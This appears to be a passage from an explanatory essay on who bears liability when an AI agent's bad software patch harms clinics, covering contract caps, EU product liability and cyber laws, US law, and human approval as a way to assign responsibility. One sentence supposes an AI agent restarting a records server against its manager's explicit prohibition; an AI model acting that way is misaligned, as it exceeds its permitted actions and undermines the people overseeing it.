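Suppose a security vendor's AI agent, which runs on another company's model, patches a clinic's booking software. The booking company automatically releases the patch, which corrupts the appointments of 500 clinics. Each clinic loses $30,000, for a total of $15 million.

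If the booking company's contracts cap its liability at $6,000 per clinic, it owes the clinics at most $3 million, and they bear the other $12 million. If the security vendor's liability to the booking company is capped at $100,000, the booking company bears $2.9 million, and the vendor and the model maker share the remaining $100,000. A court might set aside some of these caps, but the vendor and the model maker could easily pay the least, even if one of them made the mistake.

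An injured patient would have a stronger claim in the European Union. A new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult. The maker is also liable for faulty updates under its control and can't use a contract to escape liability to the patient. The maker of the AI model can be liable too if the model counts as a defective component.

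The directive would not help the clinics recover lost income, because it compensates only people, and only for certain kinds of harm. It also excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who merged a bad patch would therefore not be liable under it, but a company that sold a product containing that patch could be.

An operator can also become a manufacturer under the directive by substantially modifying a product outside the original maker's control and putting it into service. A small security fix probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. But a hospital that lets its own AI agent rewrite a supplier's program could take over some of the supplier's liability.

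From December 2027, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of many digital products to turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate and let users opt out or postpone them. Under the law, automatic updates may not be appropriate for professional networks and industrial sites, where they could interrupt operations. Since September 2026, makers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

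The United States has no comparable general law. State law mostly governs product liability, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. How much a business can recover often depends on its contract. Federal health privacy rules also require a clinic to protect patients' records whoever wrote the software, so regulators may question the clinic first after an AI's bad patch. The government also investigated Delta after the 2024 outage but has since closed the probe, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

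### Whether responsibility needs an approver

Some people defend approval even when it catches few errors, because it makes clear who is responsible. If a named engineer approved the patch, the clinic knows whom to ask, and the engineer has a reason to be careful. If nobody approved it, the booking company, the vendor and the model maker can blame one another.

But an approver can be easy to blame despite having had little control. An overloaded analyst may be the only person on record as approving a wrongful isolation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," because they take the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

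Responsibility can instead fall on whoever set the rules. The manager who decided that software could isolate servers, chose its threshold and declined to pay for a night shift had much more influence on the result than the analyst did. EU security law already works partly this way. Under the NIS2 directive, managers of hospitals, energy companies and other important organizations must approve and oversee security measures and can be held liable for failures, but they don't have to approve each blocked connection.

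This only works if the organization names a person who owns the rules, gives that person the power to stop the software, and keeps a record the software can't edit. Assigning responsibility is hardest when an AI agent breaks the rules. A manager who had forbidden the agent to restart the records server could fairly deny authorizing the restart. The hospital should still answer to its patients, since it chose to use the agent, and then try to recover the money from the vendor. It therefore has good reason to negotiate the cap on what it can recover before it lets the agent act without approval.

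Approving individual actions assigns responsibility best when the actions are rare and the approver understands what is at stake. A senior doctor asked to approve disconnecting the records server can first check that the wards have printed medication lists, and refuse if they don't.
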